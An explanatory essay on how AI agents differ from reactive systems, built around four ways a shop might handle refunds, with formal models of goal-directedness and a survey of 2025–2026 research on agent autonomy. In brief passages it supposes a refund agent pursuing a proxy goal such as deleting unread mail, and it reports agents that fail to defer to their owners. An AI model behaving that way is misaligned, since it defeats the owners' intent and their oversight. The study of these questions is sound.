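# Autonomy and human dependency in AI agents and reactive AI systems

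## Systems that answer and systems that act

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in what they do after they receive an input. A spam filter receives an email, returns a label and stops. A travel-booking system may receive a goal, such as booking the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday, and then search the timetables, compare the fares, fill in the payment form and check that a ticket has arrived. The spam filter is a reactive system because its current input determines its output and it doesn't pursue a goal over several steps. The booking system is an AI agent because it does pursue a goal over several steps, by choosing actions, usually through software tools, and observing their results.

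Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s. Most of the agents that companies now sell are newer and run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Programmers use them to write and check code, researchers to assemble reports, and businesses to handle customer service. Much of their appeal is autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a given person's involvement in a given respect. Autonomy is also why people worry about them, because people have fewer chances to notice that something is going wrong if a system needs them less often. Many writers therefore conclude that agents need more control than reactive systems do. Whether they are right depends on what exactly an agent needs people less for.

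### Four ways to handle a refund

Suppose customers of an online shop write in every day asking for refunds. The shop could handle these messages in at least four ways.

- It could use a fixed rule. A programmer writes down the conditions: the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, the order is less than 30 days old, the amount is under £50. If a request meets all of them, the software pays the customer. Otherwise it does nothing.
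- It could use a classifier, a program that has learned from old messages to attach a label such as "refund", "late delivery" or "complaint" to a new one. Staff take it from there.
- It could use a chatbot. A member of staff pastes in a customer's message, asks for a reply and gets a draft. The customer sees nothing until the member of staff sends it.
- It could use an agent. The shop connects a language model to its mailbox, its order records and its payment system, and the manager types a single instruction: clear the refund queue.

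Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that some customer-service AI agents may already search several company databases to check whether a complaint is valid. It lists refunds among the tasks they could take over in future.

### From language model to agent

The shop's chatbot and its agent could run on the same language model, which is a statistical model of text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until, for any stretch of text, it gives a probability for each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. After its first round of training, a model might just as well continue a question with more questions. Further training makes a useful answer the likely continuation.

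A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it can write "I have refunded your £38", but it cannot issue the refund. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conventional chat assistants, which describe actions, from agents, which perform them.

Tool calls allow a system built on a language model to act as well as answer. A tool call is a single request by the model to run a program, search, send a message or otherwise act outside itself. The developer includes in the model's input a list of available tools and the format for requesting each. For the refund tool, the format might consist of the tool's name, an order number and an amount. When the model's output contains a request in that format, ordinary software around the model recognises it, runs the corresponding program and adds the result to the model's next input as text. The model itself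 only produces text and has no direct access to the payment system. The shop decides which requests the software will carry out.

With a single tool call, a chatbot can look things up. To make an agent, the developer runs the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. In the shop, a run might begin with the manager's instruction and a tool call that lists the unread mail. The software returns 41 messages. The model then calls a tool to open the oldest, in which a customer asks for £38 back for a pair of boots. Another call looks up the order, and the record shows no warehouse scan. The fixed rule would stop at this point. The agent may instead check the courier's tracking page, which shows that the parcel reached the warehouse yesterday evening and is presumably waiting to be scanned. It then calls the payment system, emails the customer and moves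 on to the second message. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool call, or when the software hits a limit the developer has set on steps, time or money.

Nobody at the shop programmed the agent to go to the courier's website when a scan was missing. The model generated that step from everything that had accumulated in its input. This makes agents useful, but also harder to predict than the rule. Lassiter and Bent also use a refund agent as an example. Theirs can confirm that a returned item has arrived, restock it and pay the customer, and they imagine it doing all three on some attempts and only paying the customer on others. The order of the steps also matters, because it determines whether an agent interrupted halfway leaves the customer unpaid or the item not restocked.

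*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators and developers define these systems, attributes a system's agency almost entirely to its loop and tools rather than its model. On this account, the most advanced model in the world has no agency if people use it only to generate text, whereas a smaller, older model has a great deal once a developer places it in a loop with permission to change a database. The ICO similarly says that how agentic a model is can vary significantly with the tools around it. This seems right as a description of how these systems work. Osmond and Jego conclude from it that autonomy is not a matter of degree. That is harder to accept, because two agents with identical loops can differ considerably in how often they have to wait for somebody's approval.

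### What counts as an agent

Lassiter and Bent surveyed the research literature in 2026 and found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". Even the leading developers stress different things. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Read literally, OpenAI's definition covers the shop's fixed rule, which pays refunds independently, while Anthropic's excludes it because the rule contains no language model and directs nothing.

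In a February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, looked for common ground among the sources it reviewed. *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper by PPC Land, reports that all 18 sources mention objectives and outputs (usually actions), and that autonomy is also prevalent. Influence on the environment and the ability to adapt appear often but not always.

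The related term "agentic AI" is also used inconsistently. The OECD generally uses it for several coordinated agents that share a complex job and work on it for a long time with little supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, draws a similar line, but Osmond and Jego object that one model with tools and a goal already has everything that matters. Other writers use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably. The ICO has seen the label "AI agents" applied to chatbots with no connection to any outside tool. By that usage, the shop's draft-writing chatbot would also be an agent. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition either.

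This causes practical problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what they themselves were supposed to do. Some misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

A narrow working definition is enough for most purposes. Shapira and colleagues define an AI agent as anything that runs on a language model and can plan and take actions towards goals over multiple iterations. The shop's agent meets this definition, but its chatbot, classifier and rule do not.

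### The usual comparison

Writers, especially in industry, often explain AI agents by contrasting them with older AI. The software company [x]cube LABS describes traditional AI as "reactive", performing only when human input triggers it, and "dependent on humans", in that it "doesn't initiate action", while agentic AI is independent and goal-oriented. IBM's *What is agentic AI?* contrasts traditional models that "require human intervention" with agents that work without constant oversight. IBM's *Agentic AI vs. generative AI* compares agents with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, and describes these systems as "primarily reactive" and agents as proactive. The research papers *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also make the comparison, describing generative AI as reactive and tied to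 prompts.

Human dependency here means what a system needs from people in order to act: a start signal, a goal, information, permission, correction or a verdict on the result. Discussions of AI and dependency are often about the reverse, people who come to rely on chatbots for company or who lose a skill because software now does the work.

The comparison describes the shop's chatbot and agent well enough. The chatbot produces nothing until someone asks, and someone has to read and send every draft. The agent may work through 41 messages after one instruction. But the comparison also equates "reactive" with "dependent on people", and the four refund systems show that these are different properties. It does not distinguish between how a system's behaviour comes about, what the system needs from people, and what people allow it to do.

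| System | How its behaviour comes about | What it needs from staff for each request | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Conditions that a programmer wrote | Nothing | Pay refunds under £50 |
| Classifier | A learned link between wording and label | Someone to act on the label | Attach a label |
| Chatbot | One answer from a language model per request | Someone to ask, check and send | Nothing outside the chat window |
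| Agent | A loop of model outputs and tool results | Nothing, unless the manager requires approvals | Read and send mail, pay refunds |

The rule complicates the comparison. No system in the table is more reactive, yet it can pay out while the whole staff is asleep. It still depends partly on people, since a person wrote it and a customer's message triggers it. But in daily operation it needs no more from the staff than the agent does, and arguably less, because nobody has to tell it to clear the queue. The OECD paper makes a related point with the thermostat, which operates independently but cannot reason about goals.

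The other half of the comparison, that agents barely depend on people, is partly an empirical claim, and *Agents of Chaos* offers some early evidence against it. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email, a chat server and a virtual computer each, and kept them running around the clock while twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks. By default, software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention. An agent with a long-term goal could in principle have added its own next steps to that checklist and continued without human input, but the agents hardly ever did this. People set off most of their actions and supplied most of the high-level direction. The agents tended to ask for detailed instructions, in one case despite being told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, though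 the team saw no change in the pattern after repairing it. The study covered six agents on one software framework, with models from early 2026, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. It shows that a system can have the loop, the tools and round-the-clock operation and still wait for people much of the time.

Writers who contrast systems that answer with systems that act do not agree on which group agents belong in. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review article, includes a table that ranks four generations of AI by the part people play: "for each run" with traditional AI, "review outputs" with generative AI, "needed for the new task" with an AI agent, and "only for exceptions" with agentic AI. The ranking does not clearly show a steady decline in dependency, because reviewing an output means judging finished work while setting a new task means supplying a goal, and it is not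 obvious which of these makes a system depend more on people. Elsewhere the same review describes agents that run on language models as reactive, prompt-driven and in need of constant human correction, which is roughly how other authors describe chatbots.

Comparing reactive systems with agentic ones obscures the role of permission more than anything else. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* illustrates the difference with travel planning. Generative AI can draw up an itinerary, whereas agentic AI can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans. Much of that difference lies in access, because someone has given only the agentic system the means to book and spend. IBM acknowledges in its own comparison that an agent may still involve a person for approvals. If a shop's manager decides that every payment needs staff approval, the shop's refund agent will depend on people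 for each refund, even though its model and loop have not changed.

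## What makes behaviour reactive or goal-directed

Whether a system is reactive or goal-directed depends on how it chooses its actions. People decide what it may do, and they can change that without altering the software. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, list the standard designs in order of sophistication: systems that look up each action in a table, follow reflexes, use memory, pursue goals, or also assign a number to how good each outcome would be. Table lookup raises philosophical problems and is discussed later. The other four reduce to three, because the last two both choose an action by looking ahead to its result.

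### Three designs

In all three designs, the system receives an observation o(t) at each step t and produces an action a(t). In a reflex system, the action depends on the present observation and nothing else:

a(t) = f(o(t))

Pollett (2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that works in two rooms. It cleans the room it is in if that room is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other one. Once both are clean, it keeps moving between them forever because the program has no record of the room it has just left. The shop's fixed rule has the same form. Its observation is a refund request together with the order record, and f returns "pay" if the request meets the programmer's conditions. If a customer sends the same request twice, the rule pays twice, unless the payment system has marked the order as refunded. In that case the memory is in the order record, and the rule itself is unchanged.

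The second design has a memory of its own, a state s that each new observation updates:

s(t) = u(s(t − 1), o(t)), and a(t) = g(s(t))

Suppose the shop's software counts each customer's refunds and passes the fourth one in a year to a member of staff. It can now respond differently to two identical emails, depending on how many refunds the customer has already had that year. The software still doesn't consider what its actions will lead to, which a programmer did when choosing the number four.

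A goal-directed system makes the comparison itself. It needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a way of scoring those results:

a(t) = the action a with the highest value of Σ P(r | s(t), a) × V(r)

Here r is a possible result, P(r | s(t), a) is the model's probability of that result if the system takes action a, and V(r) is how well the result serves the goal. For each action, the system multiplies P(r | s(t), a) by V(r) for every possible result and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

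Suppose past cases suggest an 80% chance that the £38 boots have come back despite having no warehouse scan. The system might score a correct refund at +10, a refund for boots that never came back at −38, leaving an honest customer waiting at −5, and correctly withholding a refund at 0. Refunding at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 38 = 0.4, and waiting is worth 0.8 × (−5) = −4. Checking the courier's page first might subtract 0.5 for the delay, but it shows whether the boots came back, so the system refunds only when it should. That is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5. The system therefore checks the page, although nobody wrote a rule about couriers. If the courier's website were down, checking would subtract 0.5 and reveal nothing, so the system would refund at once.

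Nobody programs a language model to do this sum. The shop's agent may do something equivalent when it opens the courier's page, but that has to be tested, which is surprisingly hard.

### Reactive systems that run by themselves

None of these formulas includes a person. A reflex system that gets its observations from a sensor or a mailbox can run for years without anyone's help. The computer scientists who first tried to define software agents knew this.

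In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed that an agent has four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) explains each one. An autonomous agent acts without direct intervention by humans or other agents and controls its own actions and internal state. A social agent interacts with people and other agents when that helps with the work. A reactive (or "responsive") agent perceives changes in its environment and responds to them in time. A pro-active agent also takes the initiative to pursue its goals.

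This list includes reactivity as something an agent must have. If a customer writes again to say she is keeping the boots, a refund agent that continues with its plan is a poor agent. The industry comparison uses the same word for systems that only respond, which Jennings and colleagues call "purely reactive". Some of the confusion about agents comes from mixing up these two senses.

Even purely reactive systems can be autonomous. Jennings and colleagues give the examples of thermostats, the control systems of nuclear reactors, and xbiff, a small Unix program that watches a user's mailbox and displays an icon when something arrives. They count all of these as autonomous but not as agents, because none can act flexibly to meet its design objectives. They also contrast agents with MYCIN, a medical expert system that never interacted directly with an environment. A user typed in the information,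 and somebody else acted on the advice. MYCIN's reasoning was much more sophisticated than a thermostat's, but it depended more on people. A system can therefore be reactive or autonomous without being both.

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme on reactive machines. According to Jennings and colleagues, he was responding to problems with AI planning, in which a program searched through possible sequences of actions for one that would reach its goal. These programs did reasonably well in simulated toy worlds, but in realistic settings the search took so long that the best action might come too late to be useful. David Chapman also proved that in many circumstances no general procedure could solve the planning problem. Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, consisted of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles. Each behaviour continually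 turned sensor input into suggested actions, and one behaviour could suppress the output of another. The architecture used no symbolic model of the world and no search. Some behaviours also took feedback from earlier decisions, so not all of them were strict reflexes in the sense of the first formula.

These robots ran without human guidance. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) includes one of them, Herbert, with humans and most other animals as model cases of things that act. Nobody has to supply such a system's input or interpret its output. However, Jennings and colleagues point out that a purely reactive robot takes a short-term view because it decides from local information. They add that it is hard to see how such a robot could learn from experience, and that with more than about ten layers, the interactions between them become too complex to understand.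 By the early 1990s, most researchers thought that neither pure planning nor pure reaction suited most problems. Many built hybrids with a fast reactive layer at the bottom and more abstract reasoning above it.

To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later by acting. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone runs it again. A thermostat does, since the heat it turns on changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes.

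It fits badly with the rest of their paper, though. They say that every agent under their definition is "goal-oriented", meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment, but a thermostat does only that. Jennings and colleagues draw a more useful line by requiring flexibility, but they leave the word rather vague. Neither paper offers a test of whether a system is pursuing a goal.

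### What a loop does to a language model

A language model called once maps text to text. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes such models as functions with "bells and whistles". The function gives the probabilities for the next word, and the bells and whistles select a word using those probabilities. The selected word may differ between runs, but the probabilities depend only on the input text. Nothing carries over to the next call. A chatbot can refer to earlier messages because software puts them back into its input. By the first formula, the model is a reflex system with a very complicated f.

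*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on using agents for research in cosmology, gives a formula for what happens once the model runs in a loop:

a(t) ~ π(· | G, T, C(t − 1))

The system draws each action from a probability distribution π that depends on the goal G, the tools T and the context C. In the shop, G is the instruction to clear the refund queue, T is the set of tools for mail, orders and payments, and C is the record of everything the agent has done and seen. After each action, the software adds the action and its result to C. The context is therefore the state s of the second design, and the loop uses it to give the system the memory that the component inside it lacks.

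The loop also lets the system's outputs affect its later inputs by changing its environment. When the agent pays for the boots, the order record changes, and the agent will find the change if it opens the record again. Franklin and Graesser's payroll program lacked this feedback.

None of this guarantees that the system pursues a goal, since a thermostat's rule would still be reactive if it ran in the same loop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a model trained only to match the distribution of human writing as not goal-directed, and attributes the goal-directedness of chatbots to later training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) examined how far models use their abilities towards a goal they have been given. They tested each model's abilities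 on subtasks, then gave it larger tasks that required it to gather information, make an effort and carry out a plan. Most models did worse on the larger tasks than their abilities should have allowed, so a system that fails at a task may have the ability but not apply it.

### The lookup-table objection

An old worry is that the difference between reacting and pursuing a goal is only a matter of description. A system's history, h(t), is every observation and action up to step t. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a policy as a rule for choosing the next action from that history, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. Any such rule can be written as a table. For the goal-directed refund system, one line would pair the history "request for £38, no scan" with "open the courier's page",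 and another would pair the same history plus "page shows delivery" with "pay". A program that reads from this table has the form a(t) = f(h(t)), which is the reflex formula with a longer input. The program contains no goal and makes no predictions, yet it takes the same actions as the original. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up replies in this way, and argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on its internal mechanism as well as its behaviour.

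One reply is that nobody could build the table. A complete lookup table for chess would have 10^150 entries or more, according to course notes from Drake University. Pollett describes the central challenge of AI as getting rational behaviour out of a smallish program instead of a vast table. The table's size is a good reason for engineers not to worry about the objection, but it doesn't answer it. A table for a very small shop might be feasible, and it would be odd if the difference between reacting and pursuing a goal depended on storage space.

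The redescription also works in reverse. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can explain any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The distinction doesn't tell us much if we can describe every goal-directed system as a table and every rock as having a goal.

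*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't trying to stop the water. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

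Their worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, a mouse that wants the cheese and has had the chance to learn about the ice will switch to choosing left. The experiment tests whether the mouse's choice changes when the effect of its action changes.

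The condition about learning matters because an agent cannot adapt to a change it cannot discover. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could discover the new conditions over repeated trials.

Thermostats fail this test because they don't adapt when their actions have different effects. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running. Kenton and colleagues use nearly the same case and add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the air conditioner. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the two combined count as an agent on their definition. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same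 way. Training adapts the policy to the effects of its actions, but once training ends the policy is frozen and generally adapts no further.

This answers much of the lookup-table objection. If someone changes what the payment tool does, a table that covers only the old conditions will keep giving the old answers. A complete table is harder to dismiss. If its histories include a notice that the tool has changed, and it copies the original agent faithfully, it also has the right entries for that case, so from the outside it adapts as well as the original. But the process that produced those entries had to take account of what each action would lead to. The table's apparent purpose comes from how it was made, as the thermostat's does. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents in general, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

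A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine presents, supports this answer. They consider an agent that makes nearly the best choice in each of a large family of altered environments when told of each alteration. Under certain assumptions, an observer who knows the agent's goal can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate model of how the relevant parts of the environment work. The observer gradually varies the conditions and notes where the agent switches actions. The theorem does not establish how the agent stores this model, or whether it represents it at all. A complete lookup table would therefore also "contain" the model, spread over its entries. So whether a system is a table or a program matters less than how it behaves when its actions stop having their usual effects.

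Agents that run on language models are hard to classify using the account by Kenton and colleagues, which was written before ChatGPT's release. The model's weights are as fixed as those of any trained policy, but if a user adds a sentence to the input saying that the payment tool now takes amounts in pence, the agent may write 3800 where it used to write 38. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell people about such changes in ordinary language. By the same reasoning, an agent that reliably adjusts to a new tool description has a better claim to being an agent than a thermostat does, even if its weights don't change. This reliability has to be tested for each system and each kind of change.

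### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a matter of degree: a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it is after that thing helps to predict what it does. Their calculation starts from a candidate goal. It then works out what to expect from a system that pursues this goal with a given level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible, and picks the level that fits the observed behaviour best. The score is how much better this prediction does than a blind guess. For a single choice among n actions:

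score = average of log P(chosen action) − log(1/n)

For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A blind guess between two directions gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

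The score measures how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a goal. In experiments on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made the goal easier to reach, because many policies then do well and success is weak evidence of pursuing the goal. The score also depends heavily on which goals one considers. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they warn that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. One would have to measure the shop's agent against something it affects, such as the number of customers with correct refunds.

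A thermostat scores very well on this measure because the goal of keeping the room at 20°C predicts its switching almost perfectly. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it would keep switching the same way after the rewiring. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score only describes behaviour under the conditions in which it was observed, and they suggest that experiments like those Kenton and colleagues propose might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

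Rajcic and Søgaard reply that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but some of their counterexamples seem weak. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement is as good as any other. But if every action leads to the same result, knowing the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's moves, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. That seems right, because its behaviour can't provide evidence of goal-directedness in this case.

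Their point about how finely to describe a goal is much better. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same movements until someone offers it something else to eat. The same problem arises for the refund agent. "Pay everyone who is owed money", "leave no customer complaining" and "leave no unread mail" may all predict its behaviour equally well for 41 messages. They predict different behaviour when a customer makes a fraudulent claim, or when the agent finds that it can delete messages, and those are the cases in which the shop would most like to know which goal the agent has. Levine notes that this is a limit in principle, because without further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

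Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to one another, and conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Kenton and colleagues would agree with part of this, since they accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. But the answers aren't therefore arbitrary, because once the modeller has chosen to include a room, a heater and a thermostat, whether the thermostat adapts to the rewiring is a matter of fact.

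*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the open language model GPT-OSS-20B found its way through grids with walls, one step at a time, with the whole grid visible. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, which suggests it wasn't relying on memorised layouts. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. A planner that properly compared the results of its moves would have had no reason to fetch the key. When behaviour leaves it unclear whether a system is goal-directed, looking inside the system might help.

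The team then trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned in text about its next move, the probes could recover a rough map with the model's own position and the goal, along with plans several steps long. After the reasoning, they recovered less of the map and more about the immediate step. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing the third design inside a language-model agent, but the study covered one fairly small model on a simple task, and a probe can find information that the model barely uses. Rajcic and Søgaard would add that probing has the same difficulty as watching behaviour, because the researcher must still decide beforehand which goals to look for.

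### A script, a chess engine and a chatbot that reasons

Franklin and Graesser ask what to make of a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. Companies run many scripts like this. One might email the shop's manager a list of overdue refunds at six every morning. The script is autonomous in Jennings and colleagues' sense, and it starts without a request. But it is still a reflex system, with a timer as its sensor. The clock triggers it just as a customer's message triggers the fixed rule, and it would keep sending emails even if the manager's mailbox began to reject them. A system that starts on a timer can also be goal-directed. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* started on a schedule too, and some of what they did afterwards was far more flexible.

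A chess engine is almost the reverse. It works through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects, so it fits the third formula better than anything else discussed here. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. If a programmer alters the rules in the engine's model of the game, its search will generally lead it to different moves. A program that had only learned to copy strong players' moves, with no search, might also play well, but it would carry on as before if the rules changed. The engine never starts a game on its own, though, and when it runs on a laptop beside a wooden board, it needs a person to enter the opponent's moves and carry out its own. If the same engine is connected to a website where it plays strangers all night, it meets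 Franklin and Graesser's definition, even though its search hasn't changed.

The chatbot that reasons before it answers is the hardest of the three to classify. Many current chatbots write out intermediate steps first, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Asked about the boots, such a chatbot might list the options, consider what would follow from each and recommend checking with the courier. If told that the courier's website is down, it might recommend something else. This may be goal-directed reasoning, but in relation to the shop the chatbot is still a reactive system, much like MYCIN, because it receives no new observations between the first step and the last, and its answer has no effect until a member of staff acts on it. If the shop gave it access to the courier's page and the payment system and ran it in a loop, the same reasoning would lead it to move money itself.

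## What a system depends on people for

If the shop connects its reasoning chatbot to the payment system, staff no longer have to carry out the chatbot's advice. The system still needs an instruction from the manager, permission to spend the shop's money, and somebody to notice if it pays the wrong customer. Whether it is now autonomous depends on which kind of dependence one means.

### Autonomous from whom, and for what

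Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, built a theory around this point. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) he argued that autonomy is a relation, which means that a system is always autonomous from something. He developed the idea with Rino Falcone in *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003) and *Founding Autonomy* (2004). Written out in full, the relation has four terms:

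X is autonomous from Y, for resource r, with regard to goal g

Castelfranchi and Falcone call a system X dependent on Y if X is not autonomous from Y with respect to some resource. Y can be a person, another system or the physical environment. The resource can be a skill, a piece of information, a tool or permission to act.

Suppose the refund agent has to return £38 to the customer with the boots. It needs to know whether the boots arrived and needs permission to pay. It can check the courier's website for the boots, so it is autonomous from the warehouse staff for that information. If the manager has to approve every payment, it depends on the manager for permission. When the courier's website is down, it depends on the warehouse staff again, although the agent itself has not changed. Castelfranchi (2011) therefore adds, in the lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*,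 that a system may be autonomous in one context and not in another. *Test Agents* (2018), a paper on software testing, makes the same point about an agent that can do a task by itself until it runs low on a resource.

The agent in this example has replaced some of its dependence on the warehouse staff with dependence on the courier's website. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, belonging to an organisation can also both restrict an agent and give it new abilities. The shop's refund policy limits what the agent may do, but the agent couldn't refund anybody without the shop's payment system.

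Castelfranchi also separates autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents. A system is autonomous from its environment if it does more than respond automatically to stimuli. The shop's fixed rule is not, because the request and the order record determine what it does, but it has a lot of autonomy from the staff. "Reactive" therefore describes a lack of autonomy from the environment, and "dependent on humans" describes a lack of autonomy from other agents.

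Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objects to defining autonomy for a system as a whole. People don't control everything they do or everything that happens inside them, yet nobody seriously denies that they have autonomy. Sanchis built a program that moved between computers on a network, recorded who was logged in to each one, and emailed the results to its user. It chose how to travel, and a random step could override that choice or end the run. But the user had set the task, and the program had only one way of inspecting the computers it visited. Sanchis counts it as autonomous in its movements but not in its perception. He also argues that without the random step it would be a simple program. This is less convincing, because a refund agent that ignored one customer in ten at random would be harder to command but no better at governing itself.

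The best-known distinction in Castelfranchi's 1995 paper is between executive and motivational autonomy. A system has executive autonomy if it can choose by itself how to achieve a goal, and motivational autonomy if it has goals of its own. Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, sets out Castelfranchi's conditions for full autonomy from others. The system's goals must not derive from anyone else's will, and it must be able to choose between them when they conflict. It takes on another agent's goal only if this helps it achieve one of its own. Nobody can change its goals directly, so anyone who wants it to do something else has to change what it believes.

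A new employee at the shop would meet these conditions. The employee clears the refund queue to earn a wage, and a manager who wants something else done has to give the employee a reason to do it. The employee's own goals don't have to be selfish. Castelfranchi discusses Adam Smith's butcher, who provides dinner out of self-interest, but he also allows for people who help others for those people's sake. The refund agent does not meet the conditions because the manager can give it a different goal by editing one line of text. It has considerable executive autonomy but, by these conditions, no motivational autonomy.

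### Six questions about a refund

Castelfranchi's relation applies to any resource and any goal, so a complete description of even a simple system would be very long. Six questions cover most of what a system may need from people.

The first question is who starts the work. This person need not be on staff, since a customer's email can trigger a fixed rule. The second is who sets the goal. The two answers differ if, for example, a timer starts an agent each morning on a task that a manager set months ago.

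A system may also depend on people for knowledge it lacks. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) points out that people's instructions often leave things out, and agents without the relevant common sense can misread them. For example, an agent told to "clear the refund queue" may not know whether to refund postage. It could check the shop's published policy, ask the manager, or guess. Castelfranchi (2012), in *Autonomy for AGI*, describes a related kind of independence, "autonomy in believing", which means having one's own sources of information and being able to resist false suggestions. An agent that can check the order record, for instance, doesn't have to take a customer's word that the manager has already approved a £400 refund.

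People also have to give a system access to tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes this access from autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. One agent may have many tools but often stop to ask for feedback, while another may run unsupervised in the background and only do calculations. The paper describes the first as having more agency but less autonomy.

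The last two questions are who corrects errors and who judges that the work is done. An agent can correct some of its own mistakes, for example when the payment system rejects an order number. It can also ask for help, but only if it recognises that it needs to. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) insist that the result be judged by a standard imposed from outside. They write that some agents, if asked how well they had done, couldn't answer and others would delude themselves. The refund agent decides when to stop, but it may still misjudge whether the right customers have their money.

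| Question | Fixed rule | Classifier | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The customer, by requesting a refund | The customer, by writing in | Staff, once per message | The manager, once per queue |
| Who sets the goal? | The programmer, through the conditions | Whoever chose the labels | Staff, in each request | The manager, though the agent chooses the steps |
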